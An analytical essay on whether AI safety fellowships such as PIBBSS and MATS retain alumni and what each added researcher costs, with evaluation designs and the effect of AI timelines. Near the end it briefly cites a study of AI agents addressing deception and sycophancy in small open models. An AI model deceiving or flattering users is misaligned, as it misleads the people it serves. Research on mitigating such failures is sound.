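Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This is the least reliable figure in the project, because Clay extracted the information with AI tools and then judged by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high. The sample probably favors people who stayed, since those who returned to their original field have little reason to mention three months of AI safety research publicly. Even the 31 PIBBSS profiles cover fewer than half of the 73 alumni that PrincInt counts.

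One reader asked how many alumni worked for the companies building the most advanced AI. Clay said about 30, or 4.5%, worked at those companies outside their safety teams. Some definitions of staying in the field are based on employers and would include these people, although they may be working on products.

### MATS as a comparison

In its call for summer 2026, MATS wrote that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. In another notice for the same program, MATS applied both figures only to people who graduated before 2025. The narrower claim is more informative because everyone it covers had been out of the program for at least a year.

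*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports an earlier survey, which 72 alumni of the first four MATS programs answered in early to mid-2024. Of the 72, 78% were working or interning on alignment or the control of AI systems, or doing alignment research independently. But the respondents were 46% of those alumni, and a figure like this depends heavily on who replies.

That is about 56 of the roughly 157 alumni. The retention rate would be 36% if everyone who didn't answer had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed. The true rate is probably below 78%, since people who have left have less reason to fill in a survey about alignment careers, but how far below is unknown.

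MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that these came mostly from engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper limit. The results are also inconsistent. The figures for nine cohorts put about 95% of respondents at AI safety organizations, while the commentary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. In the latest cohort, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company. Some employers might count as both, but such a large overlap isn't believable, so these percentages are not a sound target for organizers.

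The alumni surveyed most often said they had been helped by better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). A historian or biologist new to alignment would start with little of this, even after a distinguished career.

MATS's retention figures would be a misleading standard for PIBBSS even if they were perfectly accurate. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd of MATS explains that MATS selects people who suit established mentors and mainly teaches them scientific and engineering skills. Employers already want such people. A program that recruits a geometer or an ant biologist could have lower retention just because its task is harder.

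### Where the outsiders are now

PIBBSS had about 50 fellows in its first three seasons. PrincInt's home page lists recent jobs for five of them, and Matthew Clarke, the former cancer researcher, is at the UK AI Security Institute.

| Most recent post | Fellows | Who (season) |
|---|---|---|
| University | 3 | Daniel Herrmann (2022), Gabriel Weil (2023), Agustín Martinez Suñé (2024) |
| AI company | 1 | Jan Hendrik Kirchner (2022) |
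| Government | 1 | Matthew Clarke (2024) |
| Another fellowship | 1 | Eleni Angelou (2023) |

These six people can't be used to estimate a retention rate, because PrincInt chose five of them to recommend its programs and was unlikely to choose anyone who had left the field. Absence from the table doesn't suggest that a fellow left. Ammann and Nešić mention, without giving numbers, that other 2023 fellows taught university courses on AI safety, joined the Astra Fellowship or the safety organization Apart, or took longer posts at PIBBSS.

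The philosophers from the 2023 fellowship are also hard to track. The Center for AI Safety lists what they wrote that year but not where they work now. Their later work is only partial evidence, but it shows that at least four of the dozen still had some connection with AI safety in 2025. Thornley led a project for new researchers, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reviewed approaches to safety, and Harding published a paper with Kirk-Giannini on the definition of AI safety.

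If academics with papers on AI safety count as staying in the field, at least a third had stayed after two years. But philosophy journals are slow, so a paper published in 2025 may report work finished in 2023 by someone who has since left the field. Thornley's project is better evidence of staying because it was new.

Organizers could replace most of this guesswork by emailing each former fellow once a year to ask how many days a week they spend on alignment. They would still have to publish how many people replied.

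### Careers that ended differently

Kirchner is the clearest example of a fellow who stayed in the field. He moved from neuroscience to OpenAI, where he built and tested Scott Aaronson's watermark, and now works at Anthropic. Fellows who stay can also help bring in others from their discipline. In 2023, for example, Kirchner mentored Nischal Mainali, a PIBBSS fellow who was applying geometric methods from neuroscience to language models.

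Herrmann stayed in philosophy and is an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He writes that the relationships and experiences from the fellowship still affect how he thinks about his work, and that he tries to connect academic philosophy with AI safety. He has left the alignment field if only jobs at alignment organizations count. Whether he has left if academic work also counts depends on how much of his research is about alignment, which his job title doesn't show.

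Adam Shai, a neuroscientist with a doctorate from Caltech who had worked at Stanford, took an unusual route because the job he wanted did not exist. With support from PIBBSS, he helped find that neural networks contain the patterns computational mechanics predicts. According to PIBBSS, he then founded Simplex to continue this research and planned to supervise MATS fellows. MATS also lists Simplex among the startups its alumni co-founded, so adding up the two programs' successes would count Simplex twice.

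Angelou is still in the field but has moved to another temporary program. In 2023 she tested how easily prompts could steer language models and wrote about the difficulties of studying their behavior. PrincInt later listed her as a winter 2026 fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

People who left the field are much harder to trace. PIBBSS's public reviews name none of them, and someone who has returned to chemistry is unlikely to write about it on an alignment forum. A hypothetical case can at least show how someone might leave without deciding to.

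Suppose an evolutionary biologist finishes a fellowship in September with a promising experiment and a year left on a postdoc. Hiring committees for that fall's faculty jobs want papers about evolution, so the biologist plans to finish the AI experiment on weekends. By spring, newer models have replaced the ones in the experiment, and the mentor is busy with another fellow. The biologist accepts a job in a biology department and still reads alignment papers occasionally.

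### Tenure and journals

An assistant professor in the United States usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. The department bases its decision largely on publications and letters from experts in the same discipline. Two years of alignment research can leave a gap in that record, even if the work is excellent.

The remedy with the clearest results is to produce work that counts in both alignment and the researcher's original field. Weil wrote a law article and kept the post at Touro, and the philosophers published in philosophy journals. This doesn't work for every subject. Clem von Stengel, who directed the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship, wrote in the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS* that basic research on minds and agents has no publication venue of its own. ILIAD's proceedings partly fill this gap, but a workshop paper is unlikely to impress a tenure committee.

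Funders can also pay academics who want to keep their university jobs. PIBBSS was willing to do this from the start, and offered part-time versions of its longer posts. Fernando Rosas, a lecturer at the University of Sussex with more than 125 papers on complex systems and related subjects, took one of these posts. He had seen only engineers building bigger models and vague discussions of policy, and did not know where he might fit in until he went to a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024. A researcher with such a long publication record can risk trying a new subject, but someone three years from a tenure decision may have to wait.

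### The months after the last stipend

The final month of a fellowship is a bad time to start looking for funding. For example, a fellow whose stipend ended in mid-September 2025 could have applied to The Alignment Project on its 10 September deadline, but UK AISI didn't announce the grants until February 2026. The fellow would have needed about five months of other income, and most applicants got no grant.

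Paying someone the PIBBSS stipend of $3,000 a month through the five-month gap would cost $15,000. PIBBSS has estimated that adding one fellow costs about $30,000, so it could support two people through the gap for the same amount. It would still have to choose whom to support, and some recipients would leave when the extra money ran out.

Fellows and mentors in PIBBSS's 2024 program asked for more structured support after it ended, according to PIBBSS's review. PIBBSS promised to improve this support for 2025 but does not seem to have published the results. Iliad promised to help its residents find further funding but has not published results either. Organizers who want to offer such help should probably begin around the middle of the program, when fellows have work to show funders and still have an income.

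PIBBSS's most ambitious remedy was its affiliate program, which started in January 2024. *Become a PIBBSS Research Affiliate* offered $5,000 a month for six months, and a possible extension to a year after a review. Affiliates followed their own research agendas and had a call with an adviser about every two weeks. In return, they wrote a report each quarter and attended research retreats. PIBBSS hoped to give promising people a "serious long-term home", including permanent jobs for some.

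PIBBSS never had enough affiliate places for everyone who finished a fellowship. It expected to hire two to six affiliates in the first six months, soon after a season with 18 fellows, and it also welcomed applicants who hadn't been fellows. *PIBBSS is hiring in a variety of roles* describes one aim as "Reverse-MATS", or bringing in established academics with neglected expertise. Nešić wrote that because places were so few, PIBBSS chose affiliates for their research records, partly through personal recommendations. A fellow with an unfinished first project would have found it hard to compete with an established researcher such as Rosas.

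The known results are good but few. They include Shai's work, the founding of Simplex, and a study of lying in language models that a workshop at a major machine-learning conference accepted in 2024. Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow and one of the first affiliates, completed the study with Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski. When PIBBSS later asked for donations, it had six long-term affiliates. It does not seem to have published what happened to all of them.

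PIBBSS has since raised the pay to $6,000–$10,000 a month, but Principles of Intelligence's *Affiliate Program* says that the program is not actively enrolling anyone new. While fundraising, PIBBSS estimated that an affiliate cost $50,000 for six months. With $150,000, it could have supported three affiliates or five new fellows, and as of January 2025 it preferred to add fellows first. That is reasonable if most fellows find their own way to stay in the field. If many leave for lack of money, PIBBSS would do better to recruit fewer people and support them for longer, but it has not published the figures needed to tell which is the case.

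### Few jobs for people who don't program

Some newcomers with savings or a university salary still can't find a suitable job in alignment. Kidd calls researchers "Connectors" if they link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. They can greatly influence the field, but employers rarely advertise for them. Kidd thinks their training ideally takes 12 to 24 months, and considered MATS, which then lasted 10 weeks with an optional four-month extension, far from ideal for them.

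Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 partly for this reason. He also noted that the large funders of technical AI safety had moved toward applied research. Theorists therefore have trouble finding grants as well as jobs.

One remedy is to pair theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers, as PIBBSS does. This can help a mathematician finish an experiment and get a publication that employers recognize, but it doesn't create a job, and an employer might prefer to hire the engineer. Another remedy is to fund research posts at universities, such as the two-year posts at the Fields Institute. A few people can also found an organization, as Shai did, but they need a research program ready for several people to work on and a funder who believes in it.

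PIBBSS also changed what its researchers worked on. After two years, Ammann was not entirely satisfied with their results. She had seen promising theories lead nowhere because nobody tested them on a real system, and she wanted theorists to make predictions they could check. She supported giving about 10–15% of the places in a fellowship cohort to people with practical machine-learning projects, but worried that more than 20% would change the program's character.

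Kidd feared that PIBBSS would move too far toward mainstream interpretability and stop being a home for "weird ideas". Experiments on current models probably make fellows more employable, but a program has little reason to recruit from other disciplines if every newcomer ends up doing the work that machine-learning graduates already do. Shai's project avoided this problem because it took a theory from outside machine learning and tested it on a neural network.

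### Moving to where the work is

Many alignment jobs and shared offices are in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. A postdoc without a partner may be happy to move there after a fellowship, but someone whose partner works elsewhere may not. Immigration rules can also prevent a move. The Anthropic fellowship, for example, doesn't sponsor visas.

PIBBSS let affiliates live anywhere and offered some help to those who wanted to move closer to other researchers. It still expected them to attend its retreats, and told a possible applicant in the Bay Area who had no valid passport that about half of these would be in Europe. PIBBSS has not reported whether letting affiliates live anywhere helped them stay in the field.

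Martinez Suñé did move, and is now at Oxford. In 2024 he worked at PIBBSS on combining language models with automated planning to give measurable safety guarantees, and the fellowship led directly to a postdoctoral offer. He also began setting up an AI safety scholarship program for Argentina, which could let others start without leaving home, though they would still need somewhere to work when the scholarship ended.

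## Judging whether a program was worth its cost

A former fellow who still works on alignment counts in a program's favor only if they would not be doing so without it. Good teaching can produce a high retention rate, but so can admitting people who had already decided to move into the field. An evaluator has to separate these effects, estimate the value of what the program added, and compare it with what the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

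### An evaluator's procedure

Much of the work comes before the program starts, because few people can say accurately two years later what they would otherwise have done.

1. **Name the alternative.** The funder writes down what else it would do with the money, such as giving grants to people already in alignment or paying for more places at MATS. Without this, the evaluator can work out what a program cost but not whether it was a good buy.
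2. **Ask every applicant for a plan B.** Applicants say on the form what they will do if they don't get a place. Someone who has also applied to three other alignment fellowships will probably enter the field anyway. The people choosing fellows shouldn't see the answers, or applicants will write whatever sounds best.
3. **Count the whole cost.** This includes staff, housing and unpaid time. PIBBSS had 121 applicants in 2022. If each spent five hours applying, that comes to about 600 hours. Twenty fellows who each get an hour of a mentor's time a week use only 240 hours in 12 weeks.
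4. **Follow everyone up on the same date.** Two years after the program is late enough for most temporary posts to have ended. The list has to include people who dropped out and people who don't reply.
5. **Publish a range.** Some plan Bs will be unclear. The evaluator can calculate the result once as if all those people would have entered alignment anyway, and once as if none would.

### Four kinds of benefit

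In its review of 2024, PIBBSS sorts the fellowship's benefits into four kinds, each of which needs its own measure: career changes, research, benefits to mentors and links between fields. It concedes that some benefits are hard to pinpoint.

| Benefit | How to measure it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviewers from alignment and from the home field score the work without knowing who wrote it, alongside work from other programs | Counting papers and talks |
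| Added researchers | Count the people who spend at least a day a week on alignment two years later and would not have entered otherwise | Counting everyone who stayed |
| Mentors' own work | Mentors write down beforehand what they would do with the time, then say afterwards which use was better | Asking only whether they would mentor again |
| Links between fields | Count joint papers, grants and students among people who had not worked together before | Counting contacts |

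The choice of measure matters most when counting links between researchers. One PIBBSS fellow in 2023 reported serious research collaborations with five new people, about ten actual or potential collaborators, and about 30 people they would feel comfortable contacting with a question. An evaluator could credit that fellow with 5, 10 or 30 links. Counting only joint work is safest, because people may never contact someone they feel comfortable writing to.

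Missing survey answers matter more for mentors. Eight of PIBBSS's 14 mentors in 2022 said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, but four didn't respond, so the share among all 14 could be anywhere from 57% to 86%.

Adding the four benefits together would count some things more than once. If a fellow and a mentor write a good paper, that one paper would count as research, as a benefit to the mentor and as a link between fields.

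### The cost of an added researcher

Added researchers are the easiest benefit to price:

cost per added researcher = total cost ÷ (participants × share who stay × share of those who would not have entered otherwise)

A hypothetical program costs $900,000 and has 18 fellows. Two years later, six are still in the field, but two of them would have entered it without the program. The program therefore added four researchers, at $225,000 each.

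| Of the six who stayed, how many would have come anyway? | Added researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | $150,000 |
| 2 | 4 | $225,000 |
| 4 | 2 | $450,000 |
| 5 | 1 | $900,000 |
| 6 | 0 | No added researchers |

The retention rate is 33% in every row. If the evaluator misjudges one person's plans, the cost per added researcher changes by at most $75,000 near the top of the table but by $450,000 near the bottom. A program that recruits people who already planned to enter the field is therefore more expensive per added researcher and harder to evaluate.

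The formula counts only people who would not otherwise have entered the field, so it undervalues a program that brings people in sooner. If the two who would have come anyway each arrived a year early, the program also added two years of research. An evaluator can account for this by counting years of full-time work instead of people.

The formula also leaves out the new researchers' salaries after the program. If the four stay for three years at $100,000 a year each, their salaries add $1.2 million, bringing the total to $2.1 million for 12 years of research, or $175,000 a year. A funder who could immediately hire a capable alignment researcher for $100,000 a year should do that, unless the newcomers can do something the available people can't. Academics need no salary from alignment funders if their universities keep paying them, as when a law school continues to employ a professor who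 now writes about AI.

Holton (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, made this kind of comparison for a program in which teams of newcomers work on research projects. Holton and colleagues tentatively concluded that creating researchers through the camp was slightly more valuable than funding typical AI safety projects. The result depended on how good they assumed the new researchers were, and researcher quality is also the main uncertainty for a program that recruits biologists or philosophers.

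### What PIBBSS cost

The cost of PIBBSS's first fellowship is the easiest to estimate. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (*December 2021*) list a $305,000 grant for it from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on reducing catastrophic risks. Three months of stipends for 20 fellows would have taken $180,000 of that. If PIBBSS had no other money for the season, each fellow cost $15,250.

PIBBSS thought the fellowship had a significant counterfactual effect on 12 of the 20 fellows. If all 12 became alignment researchers, the cost was about $25,000 per researcher. That assumption is too generous, because some of the 12 may only have learned about AI risk. If the fellowship added only one researcher, the cost was $305,000.

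The fellowship has since attracted much larger sums. Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 in March 2023. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three more grants in April 2025, totaling $1,686,290, about seven times as much. It doesn't list the number of fellows or seasons the money was for.

Judging by its alumni count, PIBBSS had about 23 fellows in 2025, and it planned for about 20 in each of the next two seasons. The grants came to about $73,000 per fellow if they paid for 2025 alone, $39,000 if they covered two seasons, and $27,000 if they covered three.

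The table turns these amounts into a cost per added researcher. The top row uses PIBBSS's own estimate for 2022 and counts everyone in that estimate as an added researcher. The middle row uses the result of the invented program, and the bottom row is a pessimistic guess.

| Fellows who become added researchers | Grants cover one season (23 fellows) | Two seasons (43) | Three seasons (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
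| 12 in 20 | $122,000 | $65,000 | $45,000 |
| 4 in 18 | $330,000 | $176,000 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $1,466,000 | $784,000 | $535,000 |

The highest figure is over 30 times the lowest, and both are consistent with the public record. The true costs are probably higher in every column, because PIBBSS had other income. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,014,000 for PIBBSS's general work. Of this, $994,000 was a matching pledge, which PIBBSS could claim only by raising money from other donors.

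PIBBSS's own estimates of the cost per fellow are lower because they are marginal costs, the price of one more fellow when the staff, office and retreats are already paid for. Its head of operations once told donors that PIBBSS could add a fellow for about $20,000, and a later fundraising page gives a figure of $30,000. The same page lists three budgets for the whole organization. The smallest is $1.2 million for a year with 10 fellows, or $120,000 per fellow. The middle one is $3 million for 18 months with 20 fellows, or $150,000 per fellow, though both budgets also pay for technical staff and reading groups.

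A donor deciding whether to pay for a twenty-first fellow should use the marginal cost, while a funder deciding whether the fellowship should exist should look at the average cost of running it, excluding the cost of the organization's other work. PIBBSS would have to publish the fellowship's accounts separately for funders to calculate that average.

### Why the present evidence is weak

Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the PIBBSS grant for the Long-Term Future Fund, worried that people with little background in AI safety might not stay in the field. The fund made the grant anyway, partly to find out how well a program could retain them. After the first season, PIBBSS wrote that it had seen nothing to confirm this worry but that it was largely too early to tell. Ammann and Nešić believed that the 2023 season led to more career changes that would not have happened otherwise than the first season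 did, but they gave no number. Five years after the grant, PIBBSS does not seem to have published a retention rate.

Almost all the evaluations come from organizers, and donors don't always provide an independent check. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd wrote that he didn't know how to evaluate such speculative research and would rather defer to experts, and he suggested that PIBBSS was well placed to provide that expertise. He also hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows.

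Professional evaluators can disagree widely too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its evaluators into three groups in 2025. Three people in one group recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, while six in another recommended $12,000. An evaluator has less reason to support an organization that others are already funding, so these recommendations weren't independent. But the gap is so large that a donor probably shouldn't rely on one expert's opinion.

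Small cohorts would make retention rates uncertain even if everyone answered every survey. If 6 of 18 fellows stay, the program's long-run retention rate could easily be anywhere from 16% to 56%. If the rate rises from 33% to 50% the next year in another cohort of 18, only three more people have stayed, which could be luck.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody has published what happened to the people PIBBSS rejected. The 20 or so it turned down after interviews in 2022 had passed the same earlier rounds as the fellows, so PIBBSS could learn a lot by asking what they do now. If, say, 8 accepted and 5 rejected applicants work on alignment today, the fellowship's effect was probably closer to three people than to eight. It might be smaller still, because the interviewers presumably chose the stronger candidates.

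### Applicants just above and just below the line

A better design compares applicants whom the selectors could barely tell apart. Suppose reviewers score applicants out of 100 and accept everyone with at least 72. Applicants who scored 71 and 72 differ mainly in luck. If those just above the line are much more likely to work on alignment two years later than those just below it, the program probably made the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

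Researchers have used it to study fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) analyzed every application, successful or not, for NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000. A fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

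If one extra paper is a 20% increase, similar people without the fellowship published about five. An organizer who only counted fellows' papers would find about six and might credit the program with all of them. In an earlier version, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren suggest that NIH funding has a limited effect partly because researchers who lose one grant find another.

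The same approach can measure a program's effect on careers. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* examines whether NIH fellowships help postdocs win later research funding and become independent researchers. Among applicants from 1996 to 2008, a fellowship raised the chance of winning a later research award by 4 to 6.3 percentage points. In a cohort of 20 alignment fellows, an effect of that size would add about one researcher.

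Alignment programs could well do better than that. A biologist turned down for an NIH fellowship can often stay in biology on a mentor's grant, but one turned down by PIBBSS may have no other way into alignment. A program's effect should be largest for people with no contacts in the field and smallest for those who are also applying to MATS. An evaluator could test this by comparing the two groups.

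An early advantage may not last. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compares scientists who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups looked alike before the decision, but the narrow winners did worse in the longer run. A program that measures outcomes only after a year could miss such a reversal. Evaluators also have to track people who leave, because if rejection drives out the weakest applicants, the rejected applicants who stay will look better on average.

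An alignment program would need four things to use this design:

- **A score that decides.** The method works best when a program accepts applicants in order of score. PIBBSS leaves the final decision to mentors, who may choose someone with a lower score because they want to work with them. That may be good for the project, but it means that people on either side of the line no longer differ only by luck.
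- **Records of everyone.** Organizers should keep the scores and ask on the application form for permission to contact people later, whether or not they get a place.
- **Enough people.** Suppose 40% of those just above the line work on alignment two years later, compared with 20% of those just below. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 80 people on each side, and more if the evaluator also has to correct for small differences in score. With five people close to the line on each side, PIBBSS would need 16 cohorts, or eight years at two cohorts a year. Programs would therefore have to pool their data.
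- **Money for the follow-up.** One donor, who had helped with admissions, noted on PIBBSS's fundraising page that it usually had less than a year's funding in hand, which makes it hard to plan a five-year study. Paying 160 people $50 each for three short surveys would cost $24,000, less than one extra fellow. A funder could set this aside when it makes the grant.

A lottery would be simpler. Reviewers choose the applicants they are sure about, then fill the last few places at random from those they can't separate. If four programs each did this twice a year, with 10 winners and 10 losers each time, they would have 80 people in each group within a year. Some mentors will dislike this, but they could still have a say by naming, before the draw, the borderline applicants they would be willing to take.

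### How fast AI progress changes the sum

All these calculations assume that an added researcher will have years of useful work ahead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now doubts this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

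Suppose the invented program with four added researchers ends in February 2027. If each of them then does three years of useful work, the program adds 12 years of research at a cost of $75,000 per year of research. If human research stops being useful at the end of 2027, each contributes only ten months, and the cost rises to $270,000 per year of research. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the program adds 7.7 years on average, at about $117,000 per year.

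A program that ends in February 2028 adds nothing in the fast case and the full 12 years in the slow one, for an average of six years at $150,000 each. Even on this forecast, a year's delay raises that price by less than a third, because most of the value comes from the slow case either way. The forecast is a reason to prefer quick programs, but it doesn't make slow ones worthless. The case for speed, which helped persuade Iliad to add cohorts, is stronger if research done shortly before AI overtakes people matters more than research done later.

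A deliberate slowdown in AI development would favor longer programs, because people who began a two-year post in 2027 would finish it while alignment researchers still had time to use their work. A funder who thinks a slowdown is likely should give more weight to doctoral students and postdocs.

AI also changes which skills are worth recruiting for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A program that spends three months teaching a physicist to run such experiments may be training them for work that agents already do better.

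Evaluators should allow for this when they judge fellows' research. They can give an AI agent the same question and a few thousand dollars of computing, then ask reviewers to compare the results without knowing which is which. If the agent does as well, the fellow's project added little, even if it is good, though the fellow may still have contributed by thinking of the question. Chen and colleagues tested failures that people had already defined and could measure, and a philosopher or biologist may be most useful earlier, when a risk is still vague.

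Judging safety proposals is still difficult for AI systems, as Baig, Joren and Benton found in *TASTE* and Sarah Wang confirmed with newer models in November. If agents can run a hundred experiments but can't tell which are worth running, a person with that judgment becomes more valuable.

This supports recruiting senior researchers, but only if their judgment carries over to alignment, and neither *TASTE* nor the rerun tested physicists or economists. A program could have newcomers choose between the study's 92 pairs of proposals when they arrive and again when they leave. Chance can move one person's score by about ten percentage points, so the organizer should use the cohort's average. If senior newcomers average 50% at first, which is no better than guessing, and 70% after six weeks, a short visit is enough to make their judgment useful. If they still average 50%, the host should choose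 their problems for them.

The forecast and the *TASTE* results could both be right, even though they may seem to conflict. An AI system that designs better training methods can run an experiment and check whether the score went up, but nobody can check as quickly whether a safety proposal will work on a system that doesn't exist yet. AI could therefore speed up the development of powerful systems before it gets good at judging how to make them safe. Human judgment about safety would then matter most in the next year or two, which favors six-week and three-month visits that experienced people can start soon.

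A funder can also make a slow program depend less on the forecast. Someone starting a two-year post could spend the first six months checking agents' results and judging proposals, and leave the longer theoretical work for later. If AI progresses more slowly than forecast, the funder loses little, because a newcomer to alignment needs to learn what good proposals look like anyway.
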